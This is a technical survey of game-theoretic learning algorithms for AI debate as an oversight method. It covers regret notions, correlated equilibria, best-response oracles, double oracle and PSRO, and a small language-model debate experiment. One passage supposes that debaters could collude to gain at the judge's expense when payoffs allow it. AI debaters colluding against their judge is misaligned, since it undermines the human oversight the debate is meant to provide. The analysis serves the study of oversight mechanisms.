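Debate payoffs have structure because a judge produces them all. If the judge is a language model, a program of fixed size can compute any cell of the strategy matrix. Theorists call a game *succinct* if a short program describes its matrix this way. A short description does not, in general, make good strategies easy to find.

A logical formula with 1,000 true-or-false variables can be turned into a game. Alice's strategies are the 2^1000 ways of setting the variables, and Bob has just one strategy. Alice scores 1 if her setting makes the formula true and 0 otherwise, so the value of the game is 1 if the formula can be made true and 0 if it can't. An algorithm that could estimate the value of every succinct game to within, say, 0.4 could therefore decide whether any given formula can be made true. That is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete,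 and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time algorithm solves it.

Finding the exact value is harder still. Feigenbaum, Koller and Shor (1995) showed that it is as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time. Some of those problems provably take exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can find the exact value, and this conclusion doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture.

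Near-optimal strategies are easier to find than optimal ones. Lance Fortnow and co-authors later showed that a randomised algorithm can construct them for a succinct zero-sum game in polynomial time if it can call a solver for NP problems. The algorithm can write these strategies down only because a short list of pure strategies is enough for each. The solver handles the search, which is the hard part, much as a best-response oracle does.

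These worst-case results show that no method is fast for every short program a judge might run. A judge who rewards clear, relevant arguments may be much easier to argue before than one who checks a thousand-variable formula. However, a sufficiently careful judge can be made to check a formula. If the question is whether a formula can be made true, the debater who says yes wins by presenting variable values that make it true, and finding those values may take exponential time.

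### Internal regret, swap regret and correlated equilibrium

In a zero-sum game, low external regret is enough to bring the average strategies close to equilibrium. For other games, theorists also use stricter kinds of regret. *Internal regret* is how much more the player would have earned by replacing one strategy with another every time they played it. *Swap regret* allows a separate replacement for every strategy.

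Suppose Alice and Bob play six rounds of rock-paper-scissors. Alice plays rock twice, against paper both times, then paper twice against scissors, then scissors twice against rock. A win scores +1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so her total is −6. Bob played each move twice, so Alice would have scored 0 by playing any one move in every round, and her external regret is 6. Replacing rock with scissors turns two losses into two wins, a gain of 4, and no other single replacement gains more, so her internal regret is 4. If she also replaces paper with rock and scissors with paper, she wins every round and scores +6, so her swap regret is 12.

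Swap regret is never smaller than external regret, because replacing every strategy with the same one is a permitted swap. Internal regret can be smaller than external regret, and it becomes almost meaningless when N is huge. Chen and colleagues observe that choosing uniformly at random keeps internal regret low, because each strategy is played with probability 1/N and replacing one of them hardly changes the expected payoff. A debater that chose at random among 2^1000 strings would have internal regret of at most about 10^−301 per round, but would lose almost every debate against a coherent opponent.

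These stricter measures are used to reach a *correlated equilibrium*. For example, when two drivers approach a crossing from different roads, a traffic light shows green to one and red to the other, with equal chances. Each driver sees only their own light, and neither gains by ignoring it. Their actions are perfectly correlated, which independent random choices could not achieve. A *coarse correlated equilibrium* is weaker because it only requires that no player gains by choosing a fixed strategy before seeing a recommendation.

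*The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) states that the record of joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria if all players have vanishing external regret, and the set of correlated equilibria if they all have vanishing swap regret.

Low swap regret also gives some protection against manipulation. Anagnostides and colleagues recount that, in a matrix game, an opponent facing a learner with low swap regret can't do appreciably better in the long run than it could by openly committing to a strategy in advance. They also note that pricing algorithms with low external regret can still collude. If a debate's payoffs allowed both debaters to gain at the judge's expense, low external regret would not rule out collusion there either.

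### Why zero-sum debates don't need low swap regret

In a two-player zero-sum game, each player's *marginal* in a coarse correlated equilibrium is a minimax strategy. The marginal is the mixed strategy one gets by looking at that player's choices alone. The earlier proof for average strategies carries over, with the regret set to zero and the marginals in place of the average strategies.

The joint distribution may still be correlated. Suppose a referee picks rock, paper or scissors at random and recommends the same move to both players. They always tie, and a player who instead commits to a fixed move beforehand also breaks even on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It isn't a correlated equilibrium, because a player told "rock" would do better to play paper. But each player's marginal is the uniform strategy, which is minimax. To get a debater that is hard to beat, we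 can therefore discard the correlation and keep the marginal.

The difficulty of achieving low swap regret is irrelevant to finding minimax play in a strictly zero-sum debate. It matters for debates with more than two sides, or with payoffs that let the debaters gain together.

### The cost of low swap regret

Blum and Mansour (2007) showed how to build a low-swap-regret algorithm out of algorithms like Hedge. Their construction runs one copy for each of the N strategies, and copy i learns what to play in place of strategy i. In each round, the algorithm finds a distribution that stays the same when every strategy is replaced according to its copy's output. It plays that distribution, then gives each copy the payoffs scaled by the probability of its strategy. If every copy has low external regret, no set of replacements would have helped much.

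N copies with N weights each have N² weights in total, about 10^602 in our example. Chen and colleagues list the running time per round as N², while Buzaglo and colleagues list it as N³, perhaps because they include the time needed to find the unchanging distribution. The number of rounds also grows in proportion to N instead of ln N.

Two papers from 2023, one by Peng and Rubinstein and one by Dagan and co-authors, removed most of that growth. Their algorithms need a number of rounds that is only a power of ln N, but the power is roughly 1/e:

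| Algorithm | Regret it keeps low | Rounds for average regret e | Work per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | external | (ln N)/(2e²) | N |
| Blum and Mansour | swap | about N/e² | N² or N³ |
| Peng and Rubinstein; Dagan et al. | swap | about (ln N)^(1/e) | polynomial in N |

The number of rounds needed grows very quickly as e shrinks. If the exponent is exactly 1/e, then N = 2^1000 requires about 480,000 rounds for an average swap regret of 0.5, but about 10^57 rounds for 0.05. Dagan and co-authors also proved that no algorithm can do much better. For any number of rounds T below N/4, some sequence of payoffs, fixed in advance, forces an average swap regret of at least order 1/(log T)^5. Average external regret can shrink much faster, like 1/√T.

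An unstructured matrix requires work polynomial in N. For sequential games, Anagnostides and colleagues point out that the 2023 algorithms can be implemented with work per round polynomial in the size of the game tree. So if the tree is manageable, the main obstacle is the number of rounds.

### What is known about sequential games

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a learner in a sequential game can't avoid exponential growth in the time it needs to reach low swap regret, even though the tree links the payoffs of different plans. In their example, the learner picks one of several openings, the environment replies with one of n questions, and the learner answers yes or no. A plan therefore includes a sheet of answers to all n questions. The environment rewards agreement with certain randomly chosen sheets, which it reveals over time. Any two random sheets agree on about half of the questions,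 so seeing one doesn't help the learner guess the next. This makes a small tree behave like a matrix with exponentially many unrelated strategies.

For some games whose trees have d possible endings, getting average swap regret below e takes more than exp(c × min(d^(1/14), e^(−1/6))) rounds, for some constant c, even if the learner has unlimited computing power. This bound is weak at ordinary accuracies because its exponents are small. For e = 0.05, e^(−1/6) is about 1.65, and it reaches 100 only when e is 10^−12. The theorem still rules out any algorithm whose number of rounds is polynomial in both the size of the tree and 1/e.

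A learner has to cope with whatever its opponent does, while an algorithm that computes a correlated equilibrium from a full description of the game controls both sides. Even with this advantage, the problem seems to be hard for *polytope games*, in which each player picks a point in a region with flat sides and the payoff is linear in each player's own point. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a correlated equilibrium of such a game is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. Nobody knows an efficient way to solve the hardest of them, which include finding a Nash equilibrium (an equilibrium in independent strategies) of a two-player matrix game that isn't zero-sum.

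The proof starts from a game of imitation. One player earns more the closer its point is to the other's, and the other earns more the closer it is to f(x), where x is the first player's point and f is some complicated function. If both play single points, equilibrium means x = f(x), and finding such a fixed point is a well-known PPAD-hard problem. A correlated equilibrium can spread over many points, which might have made it easier to find. To rule this out, the proof runs several slowed-down copies of f together and shows that a short list of points that works for all of them must contain an approximate fixed point of f. (The paper credits this idea to an AI model, GPT-6 Astra.)

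The theorem applies only to algorithms that output a list of strategy combinations no longer than some fixed power of the length of the game's description. It also requires the error to be exponentially small. If a conjecture called PCP-for-PPAD is true, the hardness extends to errors that shrink only polynomially. OpenAI has claimed a proof, but Anagnostides and colleagues are treating the conjecture as open until human experts have checked the proof.

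Sequential games are a special case of polytope games, so the hardness result doesn't automatically apply to them. It is still an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for computing a correlated equilibrium of a sequential game given in extensive form, that is, as a game tree.

Weaker equilibria are easier to compute. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) restricts which replacements a player may consider. Allowing only constant replacements gives external regret, and allowing all replacements gives swap regret. Linear replacements are in between. They make the new strategy, written as a list of numbers, a linear function of the old one. Low-degree polynomial replacements are more general. If a replacement takes k numbers to describe, the paper's algorithm brings the corresponding regret below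 e in a number of rounds polynomial in k and proportional to 1/e². The paper also shows that a polynomial dependence on k is unavoidable when e is small enough.

For linear replacements, k is polynomial in the number of coordinates needed to describe a strategy. These equilibria are therefore tractable when the game tree is small enough to handle, but the tree of a natural-language debate is too large.

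## Learning with a best-response oracle

Hedge spends nearly all of its time updating the weights of statements that no debater would make. A language model can rebut an argument without going through 2^1000 candidates, and Chen and colleagues propose building this ability into the theory. They treat a capable AI as a black box, or *oracle*, that finds a good reply to whatever the opponent has played, and they count calls to the oracle instead of strategies. Hazan said in his talk that none of the algorithms in his book on the subject can handle a game of this size, but that we now have an AI to call on. As before, a strategy is a single statement, and the aim is an algorithm whose regret and work per round depend on ln N instead of N.

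### Pure and smooth oracles

Write A(i, j) for Alice's payoff, between 0 and 1, when she makes statement i and Bob makes statement j. Bob has made the statements j₁, …, j_t so far. A *pure oracle* returns the statement with the highest total payoff against them:

- the i that maximises A(i, j₁) + … + A(i, j_t).

A *smooth oracle* adds a random number r_i to each statement's total before choosing:

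- the i that maximises A(i, j₁) + … + A(i, j_t) + r_i.

Either kind of call counts as one unit of time.

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0, and Bob has played paper, paper, scissors. Rock would have earned 1 in total, paper 1 and scissors 2.5, so the pure oracle returns scissors. If the noise added to these totals is 2 for rock, 0.3 for paper and 0.1 for scissors, the smooth oracle returns rock, which now has 3 against 2.6 for scissors.

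### Why best responses alone are not enough

The obvious way to use a pure oracle is to play whatever it returns, which is called Follow-the-Leader. This works well if Bob draws his statements independently from a fixed distribution. Dudík, Haghtalab and colleagues (2016) note in *Oracle-Efficient Online Learning and Auction Design* that regret in that case grows only as √(T ln N).

If Alice always names the answer that would have done best so far, she fails against an opponent who can predict her choice. In the holiday debate where Bob writes down his objection in advance, he can run the same calculation and prepare the objection that beats her answer, so she loses every round. Each of his objections loses to one of her two answers, so one of those answers would have won at least half of the rounds. Her average regret therefore never falls below ½.

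If both players follow the leader, the method is called *fictitious play*. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' average strategies converge to equilibrium in zero-sum games. The questions are how long this takes and whether a cleverer use of the pure oracle is faster.

*The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning* (Hazan and Koren, 2015) settles the worst case. An algorithm that can call a pure oracle and look up the payoff of any pair of statements, each at unit cost, needs a total running time of order √N to guarantee an average regret below ½. The paper also gives an algorithm that nearly matches this bound. It tracks the statements that have at some point been the best in hindsight, along with a random sample of about √N others, and reaches average regret e in time of order √N/e², up to logarithmic factors.

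This theorem bounds running time. In later papers, Buzaglo and colleagues describe it that way, while Chen and colleagues write that a *regret* of order √N is unavoidable. The two limits are related because an algorithm that does little work per round and stops before about √N rounds still has regret proportional to the number of rounds it has played.

The square root greatly reduces the number of steps, but not enough to help in practice. For N = 2^1000, it leaves 2^500 steps, or about 3 × 10^150. Even the universe-sized computer imagined earlier would take about 3 × 10^50 seconds.

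### A game in which the oracle gives nothing away

The proof builds a game where the oracle's answers are correct but useless. It divides the N = n² statements into n numbered blocks of n, each with one good statement at a random position. Alice wins a round if both players make good statements and her statement's block number is at least as high as Bob's. Otherwise she loses. Bob makes the good statements in order, one per round.

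With N = 9, the good statements might be 2, 4 and 9. Alice would win all three rounds by playing 9 each time. After Bob's first statement, 2, the best responses are 2, 4 and 9, and a pure oracle may return any of them. If it returns 2, which Alice has just heard, she plays 2, Bob plays 4, and she loses. If the oracle then returns 4, she plays 4, Bob plays 9, and she loses again.

The same thing happens at any size. Every list of statements contains a best response to itself, so the oracle can always answer with a statement Alice already knows. To get ahead of Bob, she has to find the good statement in some later block by looking up payoffs. If she checks m of the n statements in a block, she finds the good one with probability at most 2m/n. For an even chance of finding any good statement in time, she must check at least n/4 statements in total, which is √N/4.

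Bob's moves here are fixed in advance, whereas in debate both sides learn. Hazan and Koren prove a similar bound for two learning players in a zero-sum game. They treat each strategy as a string of bits, and two strategies are neighbours if they differ in one bit. Every strategy has a height, and only one, the peak, has no higher neighbour. The player with the higher strategy wins, except that if both play the peak, the payoff is ¼ or ¾ depending on whether the peak's height is even or odd. A best response to any list of strategies is the highest of their neighbours, so each call to the oracle moves the players one step uphill. David Aldous showed in 1983 that for some landscapes of this kind there is no fast way to find the peak. So even estimating the value of the game to within ¼ takes √N steps, up to logarithmic factors.

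At equilibrium in this game, both players play the peak. This strategy is pure and takes a thousand bits to write down, so the only difficulty is finding it. The analogue in debate would be a model that can always find an argument slightly better than the existing ones but needs an astronomical number of improvements to reach the best one.

### Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader

A smooth oracle avoids this lower bound. The standard algorithm, *Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader*, calls the oracle once per round. Chen and colleagues take the algorithm from Kalai and Vempala (2005), and the idea goes back to James Hannan in 1957.

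1. For every statement i, draw a random number r_i from an exponential distribution with mean 1/η.
2. Play the statement with the largest total of past payoffs plus noise.
3. Observe Bob's statement, add the new payoffs to the totals, and repeat. Against an opponent who adapts to Alice's play, draw fresh noise every round.

To see why this works, suppose Alice could add the coming round's payoffs to her totals before choosing. If she always played the leader under those updated totals, she would have no regret except what the noise causes. In reality she has to choose before she sees those payoffs, so she loses at most 1 in each round where they would have changed her choice, and nothing in the other rounds. She therefore wants her choice to be stable, meaning that one more round of payoffs rarely changes it.

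Exponential noise keeps Alice's choice stable. Suppose statement i leads. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so however much noise i needed to take the lead, it leads by more than 1 with probability at least exp(−η) ≥ 1 − η. One round cannot overturn such a lead, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Alice's choice therefore changes with probability at most η per round, which lowers her total payoff by at most ηT.

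The noise itself costs her at most (ln N)/η, since the largest of N exponential random numbers exceeds the average one by no more than that. Her expected regret is at most

ηT + (ln N)/η,

which equals 2√(T ln N) for η = √(ln N / T). With N = 2^1000, about 1.1 million rounds bring the average regret down to 0.05, with one oracle call in each.

If the noise is Gumbel noise (a bell-shaped distribution with a longer tail on the right) of a suitable scale, the probability that statement i comes out on top is exactly proportional to exp(η × its total past payoff). Chen and colleagues use this identity in their proofs. It is also Hedge's rule for choosing a statement, so one call to the smooth oracle replaces Hedge's 10^301 weight updates, and about 139,000 calls are enough for an average regret of 0.05. This number is small because the analysis counts each call as one unit of work, even though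 the oracle performs the step that made Hedge infeasible.

The noise also explains why Hazan and Koren's game is no longer hard. Many good statements are tied for first place, and most are in blocks that Bob hasn't reached. A pure oracle can break the tie in favour of an old one, but a smooth oracle has to break it at random. So once past payoffs outweigh the noise, the smooth oracle soon gives Alice a statement from a later block.

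Low external regret is enough in a zero-sum game, so a strictly zero-sum debate over single statements needs only this algorithm and a smooth oracle.

### The algorithm for internal and external regret

The main algorithm of Chen and colleagues also works for games that aren't zero-sum. It keeps both internal and external regret low, which matters because, as we saw, a player in a huge game can achieve low internal regret by talking gibberish.

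The algorithm applies the perturbed-leader idea to *modifications* of Alice's play instead of to statements. A modification either replaces statement i with statement j whenever Alice plays i, or replaces everything she plays with a single statement. There are N² + N of them. Each round has five steps:

1. **Perturb.** Give each modification a score equal to what Alice would have earned by applying it in every past round, suitably scaled, and add Gumbel noise.
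2. **Sample.** Ask the smooth oracle for the modification with the highest noisy score. Do this S times, with fresh noise each time.
3. **Average.** Give each modification a weight equal to its share of the S answers. The result is a mixture of at most S modifications, out of about 10^602.
4. **Solve.** Find a mixed strategy that stays the same when this mixture of modifications is applied to it.
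5. **Play.** Use that mixed strategy, observe Bob's move, and start again.

Suppose S is 4, and the oracle answers "replace A with B" three times and "replace B with A" once. The unchanged strategy, or *fixed point*, plays A with probability ¼ and B with probability ¾. The mixture moves probability ¼ × ¾ from A to B and ¾ × ¼ from B to A, so the two shifts cancel.

At the fixed point, applying the mixture of modifications to Alice's strategy doesn't change her payoff, so she earns what the mixture earns. Perturbed-leader learning ensures that this mixture does almost as well over time as the best single modification, so no single modification would have earned Alice much more than she got.

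Earlier methods also rely on fixed points, but they have to solve for N probabilities. Averaging S sampled modifications keeps the problem small because they involve at most 2S statements, so a linear program with about 2S unknowns is enough. With S = T ln(T/δ), the sampling error is below 1/√T in every round with probability at least 1 − δ.

Theorem 5 of the paper states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, both the internal and external regret after T rounds are at most of order √(T ln N). Each round takes S calls to the smooth oracle, plus a fixed-point computation whose running time is polynomial in T and ln(1/δ) and does not depend on N.

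The algorithm still requires a lot of computation. If we set the constant in the regret bound to 1, reaching an average regret of 0.05 takes about 277,000 rounds. With δ = 1%, each round needs about 4.7 million oracle calls, or over 10^12 in total. At one call per second, that would take about 40,000 years. Hazan himself said that the algorithm "is not yet practical".

In his talk, Hazan described the result as finding a correlated equilibrium in time polynomial in ln N. This is true only in a weak sense, because the theorem bounds internal regret, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the standard conversion to swap regret multiplies the bound by N. They avoid this factor only in a special case, where few statements can earn much.

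### The search inside the oracle

The most basic objection is that finding a best response is itself a search over N statements. In the earlier game built from a logical formula, Alice could use a single call to a pure oracle to find out whether the formula can be made true, so probably no program can efficiently provide such an oracle for every judge.

Dudík and colleagues defend the convention by arguing that playing well against a changing opponent is at least as hard as finding a best response to a known record of play. Since a learner needs that ability anyway, it makes sense to assume it and ask what else is required. Oracle algorithms can also be useful when the oracle is only a good heuristic. In auction design, their application, the best-response problem has no known fast worst-case algorithm, but integer-programming software often solves it quickly. Likewise, if training produces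 models that are good at finding winning arguments, an oracle algorithm can use them even if no one knows how they find those arguments.

But a best-response oracle has to find a single statement that does well on average against everything Bob has said in past rounds, so a language model that can rebut one argument isn't enough. After 139,000 rounds at about 270 tokens per statement, Bob's past statements total about 38 million tokens. The model also has to weigh these statements correctly, even though a reply that refutes one may be irrelevant to another.

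### The noise, and how to make it smaller

Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader needs one random number for each of the 2^1000 statements. A pseudo-random function could generate each one on demand, so they wouldn't have to be stored. The main difficulty is finding the statement with the highest payoff plus noise. With independent noise, two nearly identical statements get unrelated random numbers, so a search can't work its way from good statements to better ones.

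We also cannot treat the noise as a small addition to a pure oracle, because a smooth oracle is a much stronger assumption. If a general method could turn pure oracles into smooth ones with little computation, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader would beat Hazan and Koren's lower bound, which is impossible.

Dudík and colleagues avoided both problems for games with the right structure. They pick a short list of k test statements that Bob might make. Each round, the algorithm draws a random weight for each test statement and adds the statement to the record as if Bob had made it that many times. Then it calls an ordinary pure oracle on the enlarged record. The added statements serve as the noise, which requires only k random numbers instead of N.

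Any two of Alice's strategies must earn different payoffs against at least one test statement on the list. In rock-paper-scissors, rock is enough as the only test move, since Alice's rock, paper and scissors earn ½, 1 and 0 against it. If d is the smallest difference between two distinct payoffs against a test statement, regret is of order k√T/d. The algorithm makes one oracle call per round, and the rest of its computation takes time polynomial in k and T.

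For debate, the result would be encouraging if a short list of test statements existed. When the only outcomes are a win and a loss, k statements can distinguish at most 2^k strategies, so distinguishing 2^1000 strategies takes at least 1,000 statements. If 1,000 were enough, reaching an average regret of 0.05 would take about 400 million rounds, ignoring constants, which is a large number but far smaller than 2^500.

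The list may well be long, because some arguments differ only in a subtle flaw. If the judge notices the flaw only when Bob points it out, the list must contain that objection, and likewise for every other flaw an argument might have. In Hazan and Koren's game, an extreme example, only the good statement in block 7 distinguishes the good statement in block 6 from the one in block 7, so the list needs about √N entries. Paraphrases and gibberish don't lengthen the list, because statements that always have the same payoff can count as one.

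Dudík and colleagues constructed short lists for several kinds of auction, where the payoffs follow from simple rules about bids and prices. A debate's payoffs depend on how a judge reacts to ordinary language, so it is much harder to prove that any list is complete.

*Adaptive Oracle-Efficient Online Learning* (2022) gives a condition under which a variant of this method has lower regret when some strategy loses very little. This could suit a debate in which a true and well-supported answer nearly always wins. However, *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search* (2026) points out that the constant in this regret bound depends on the number of strategies.

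### Oracles that make mistakes

A language model's reply is not guaranteed to be the best one, or even close to it, and the theory allows for only a little error. In the analysis by Dudík and colleagues, if each choice falls short of the maximum total noisy payoff over all past rounds by at most ε, the bound on average regret rises by ε. After 100,000 rounds, a statement that is only 0.01 worse per round falls short by 1,000, which makes the bound meaningless.

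This problem affects the algorithm as well as the proof. With exponential noise and 1.1 million rounds, the largest of the 2^1000 random numbers is typically about 28,000. If the oracle's answer may fall short of the best by 0.05 per past round, its total allowed error reaches about that size halfway through the game, so it can ignore the noise and return the ordinary best response. From then on it is no better than a pure oracle, and Bob may be able to predict what Alice will say.

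Hazan suggested a different standard of accuracy, under which the oracle's answers only need to come from a distribution close to the right one. If its distribution differs from Hedge's by at most d in total variation (the largest difference in probability for any set of statements), the average regret rises by at most d, since no payoff exceeds 1. This seems a more natural requirement for language models, which produce distributions anyway. Nobody can check it directly in a large game, though, because that would mean computing Hedge's distribution.

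Errors by a constant factor are also a problem. For certain kinds of oracle that always achieve at least a fraction C of the best payoff, Dudík and colleagues can guarantee a fraction C of the best fixed strategy's payoff. In an evenly matched debate with C = 0.8, this guarantees winning only 40% of the time, so the opponent may have a large advantage.

Recent work keeps adding conditions:

- *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) describes a method by Suggala and Netrapalli (2020) for strategies that are points with a limited number of coordinates. It needs only one random number per coordinate, and the oracle can be approximate. A neural network's parameters are such a point, but there may be billions of them.
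- *Improved and Oracle-Efficient Online ℓ₁-Multicalibration* (2025) gives an algorithm for a forecasting problem that makes one oracle call per round. To construct the oracle efficiently, it assumes either that the forecaster knows in advance which situations can arise or that a small set of situations is enough to tell the candidate rules apart.
- *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms* (2025) considers players who try to steer their average results into a target region. It cannot simply plug in an approximation algorithm and has to build a more elaborate oracle from it first.
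- *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for Monotone Stochastic Optimization under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (2026) shows that an oracle's guarantee for the distribution it receives as input isn't sufficient. The oracle's choice must also carry over suitably to the true distribution. A debater that argues well against the opponents it has been shown may have the same problem with new ones.

None of these results covers an oracle that is usually good but occasionally fails in unknown ways, which is probably the best description of a language model.

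### The debate experiment

Chen and colleagues also tested whether noise helps actual language models debate. They ran the experiment between December 2023 and January 2024, with OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-16k as both debaters and the judge. They used a random sample of 100 easy questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, because the model did poorly on the hard ones.

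One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both could read the passage, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations. A debate lasted up to five rounds. After each round, the judge gave a probability for each answer and either asked for another round or voted. These probabilities served as the debaters' reward.

There were four conditions:

| Condition | Score shown to debaters | How debaters choose words |
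|---|---|---|
| Control | the judge's probabilities | always the most likely token |
| Reward noise | probabilities plus random noise, standard deviation 0.2, drawn separately for each debater | always the most likely token |
| Debater sampling | the judge's probabilities | random sampling at temperature 0.8 |
| Combined | probabilities plus the same kind of noise | random sampling at temperature 0.8 |

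All three noisy conditions produced more correct verdicts than the control, and the combined condition produced the most. Chen and colleagues give the percentages only in a bar chart. In a one-tailed test, the combined condition's advantage over the control had a p-value of 0.045. With 100 debates per condition and accuracies fairly close to 50%, that p-value corresponds to a gap of roughly 12 percentage points.

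The evidence is weak. A two-tailed test would give a p-value of about 0.09. Chen and colleagues compared three noisy conditions with the control but mention no correction for multiple comparisons. A Bonferroni correction for three tests would require a p-value below 0.017.

The cause of the improvement is also unclear. The judge gave an answer more often in the combined condition (p = 0.035), with ties and replies that the software couldn't read counted as no answer. Some of the extra correct verdicts may therefore come from debates that would otherwise have ended in a tie. Random sampling also makes a model less repetitive. In a sample transcript from the control condition, both debaters quote the same lines about expense-account lunches in three successive rounds, in support of opposite answers. Reducing such repetition could help the judge for reasons unrelated to regret.

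Even a clear improvement wouldn't have tested the theorem, which concerns players who face each other hundreds of thousands of times and choose each statement in light of all the earlier games. In the experiment, the five rounds are turns within a single debate, and nothing carries over to the next one. The models also just continue the transcript instead of searching for a best response to a record of past play.

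The noise also differs, because a smooth oracle perturbs the score of every candidate statement before choosing among them, while reward noise changes the reported score of statements the debaters have already made. Temperature sampling is closer in form, since sampling a token is equivalent to adding Gumbel noise to the model's score for each token and picking the token with the highest total. But those scores reflect how likely the model is to write each token, and Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader needs scores that reflect how well each statement did in past debates.

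Finally, Chen and colleagues measured how often the judge was right, but the theorem bounds the players' regret. Better play helps the debater with the wrong answer as well as the one with the right answer, so low regret alone is no reason to expect the judge to be right more often.

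## Playing with a small, growing set of candidate strategies

As we saw, a list of about 139,000 statements is always enough for a near-optimal strategy in the single-statement game, and a particular game may need far fewer. The *double oracle* method tries to build such a list. It starts with one strategy per player and adds only best responses, so a pure oracle is enough.

### The double oracle method

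McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003), in *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary*, introduced the method. Each player keeps a list of candidate strategies, which begins with a single arbitrary one. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which both players may use only their candidates, for example with a linear program.
2. For each player, search the full game for a best response to the opponent's strategy in that solution.
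3. If neither player gains by switching to its best response, stop. Otherwise add the best responses to the lists and repeat.

If both players start with rock, rock-paper-scissors goes like this:

| Iteration | Each player's candidates | Equilibrium of the small game | Best response in the full game | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | rock | paper | 1 |
| 2 | rock, paper | paper | scissors | 1 |
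| 3 | rock, paper, scissors | each with probability 1/3 | any move | 0 |

The method ends with all three moves on the list, because the only equilibrium uses all three. If the game had a billion more moves that each lose to rock, paper and scissors, the method would still stop in the third iteration with a table of nine cells, because none of the added moves is ever a best response to a mixture of the original three.

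When the method stops, the small game's equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the full game, because the search in step 2 covered every strategy and found none better. The method must stop because each iteration before the last adds a new strategy, and the game has finitely many.

The best responses also put bounds on the value of the game, which show how close the players are to a solution. In the second iteration, scissors would earn Alice +1 against Bob's paper, so the value of the game to her is at most +1. If she plays paper, Bob's scissors would leave her with −1, so the value is at least −1. In the third iteration, both bounds are 0. In a large game, the players can stop when the bounds are close enough.

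McMahan and colleagues tested double oracle on a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places a hidden sensor. The robot's strategies are paths, and there are far too many to list. But if the probabilities of the sensor positions are fixed, each square of the floor has an expected penalty, and a standard shortest-path algorithm can find the path with the lowest total penalty, which is a best response. On a grid of 135 × 113 squares with 92 possible sensor placements, solving the whole problem as a linear program took 8,713 seconds, partly because the computer ran low on memory. Double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 iterations. Over seven test problems, it took between 14 and 47 iterations.

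Even in this problem, calls to the path oracle took at least 90% of the running time. Debate has no equivalent of the shortest-path algorithm, so its oracle would be much slower and would make mistakes.

### Policy-space response oracles

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, replaced exact best responses with trained policies. They named the result *policy-space response oracles*, or PSRO. It works because fixing the opponent's mixture turns a two-player game into a one-player problem, which any reinforcement learning algorithm can attempt. Applied to debate, the steps would be:

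1. Give each side one starting policy.
2. Train a new policy for Alice. Before each practice debate, draw one of Bob's candidate policies from his current mixture and let it argue the whole debate.
3. Train a new policy for Bob in the same way.
4. Run debates between the new policies and all the opposing candidates, and enter the average results in a payoff table.
5. Compute a new mixture for each side from the table, and return to step 2.

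Step 5 can use different rules to choose the mixtures. The method is double oracle with trained responses if the mixtures are an equilibrium of the table, and a form of fictitious play if they give every candidate the same probability. Lanctot and colleagues warn that a policy trained only against equilibrium opponents learns nothing about positions those opponents never reach, so their rules give every candidate some minimum probability.

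Candidates in PSRO are complete policies, so the method can handle debates in which the players respond to each other. The payoff table stays small. With thirty candidates on each side, it has 900 cells. Running 100 debates per cell, or 90,000 in total, is enough to estimate each win rate with a standard error of at most 0.05.

Training the policies takes the most compute. Rudolph and colleagues point out that every iteration requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, and in their benchmarks PSRO did not outperform simpler self-play methods. The stopping rule is also less reliable than with an exact oracle, because training may fail to find a policy that gains even when one exists.

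PSRO is attractive if only a few strategies matter. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games an equilibrium uses fewer pure strategies when play lasts longer and when more hidden information comes out. In a debate with perfect information, each side needs only one optimal pure strategy. Zhang and Sandholm (2024) report in *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* that double oracle and its variants tend to reach strong play within tens or hundreds of iterations, even in games too large to list. Their examples include the video game StarCraft and a short version of Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

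### Games that need exponentially many candidates

An equilibrium that uses few strategies can still take a long search to find. Zhang and Sandholm prove this with a game in which both players simultaneously pick a whole number from 0 to n − 1. If the numbers are equal, both score 0. Otherwise the player with the bigger number wins one point, or two points if it is bigger by exactly one. At equilibrium both players pick n − 1.

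Suppose both lists contain only the number 5. The best response is 6, which wins two points, while any higher number wins only one. Once 6 is on both lists, the best response is 7, and so on. If n = 2^1000 and the starting numbers are random, the expected number of iterations is proportional to 2^1000. Stopping before the lists reach the top doesn't help, because an opponent can still win two points by going one higher.

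The rules are short enough for a simple program to check, and one can view the game as a debate in which each side writes 1,000 bits before reading the other's statement. As in Hazan and Koren's uphill game, the optimal strategy is a single pure strategy, and best responses approach it one step at a time.

How the oracle breaks ties can greatly affect how quickly the method finds the equilibrium. Without the extra point, every number above 5 is an equally good response to 5. The method finds the equilibrium almost immediately if the oracle returns the largest of these numbers, but is as slow as before if it returns the smallest.

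For zero-sum games given as trees, Zhang and Sandholm's example takes exponentially many iterations only if the starting strategies, the small games' equilibria and the best responses are all chosen as unhelpfully as possible. In the example, chance picks one of k positions and both players then choose 0 or 1, so a plan has k bits. The players have a real contest at only one position. At the others, one player already makes the best move and the opponent loses whatever it does, so those bits of the opponent's plan don't affect the payoff. An unhelpful best-response oracle can fill them in differently each time, returning exponentially many equally good plans. The example stops working if the players add only best responses that raise their payoff by some minimum amount. Zhang and Sandholm leave open whether this change guarantees fast convergence on game trees in general.

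Double oracle can also get close to equilibrium with few candidates when an exact equilibrium needs many. In the earlier game where Alice guesses Bob's hidden number, an exact equilibrium needs all N numbers, but after about 40 iterations each player has 20 candidates and the players are within about 0.05 of equilibrium.
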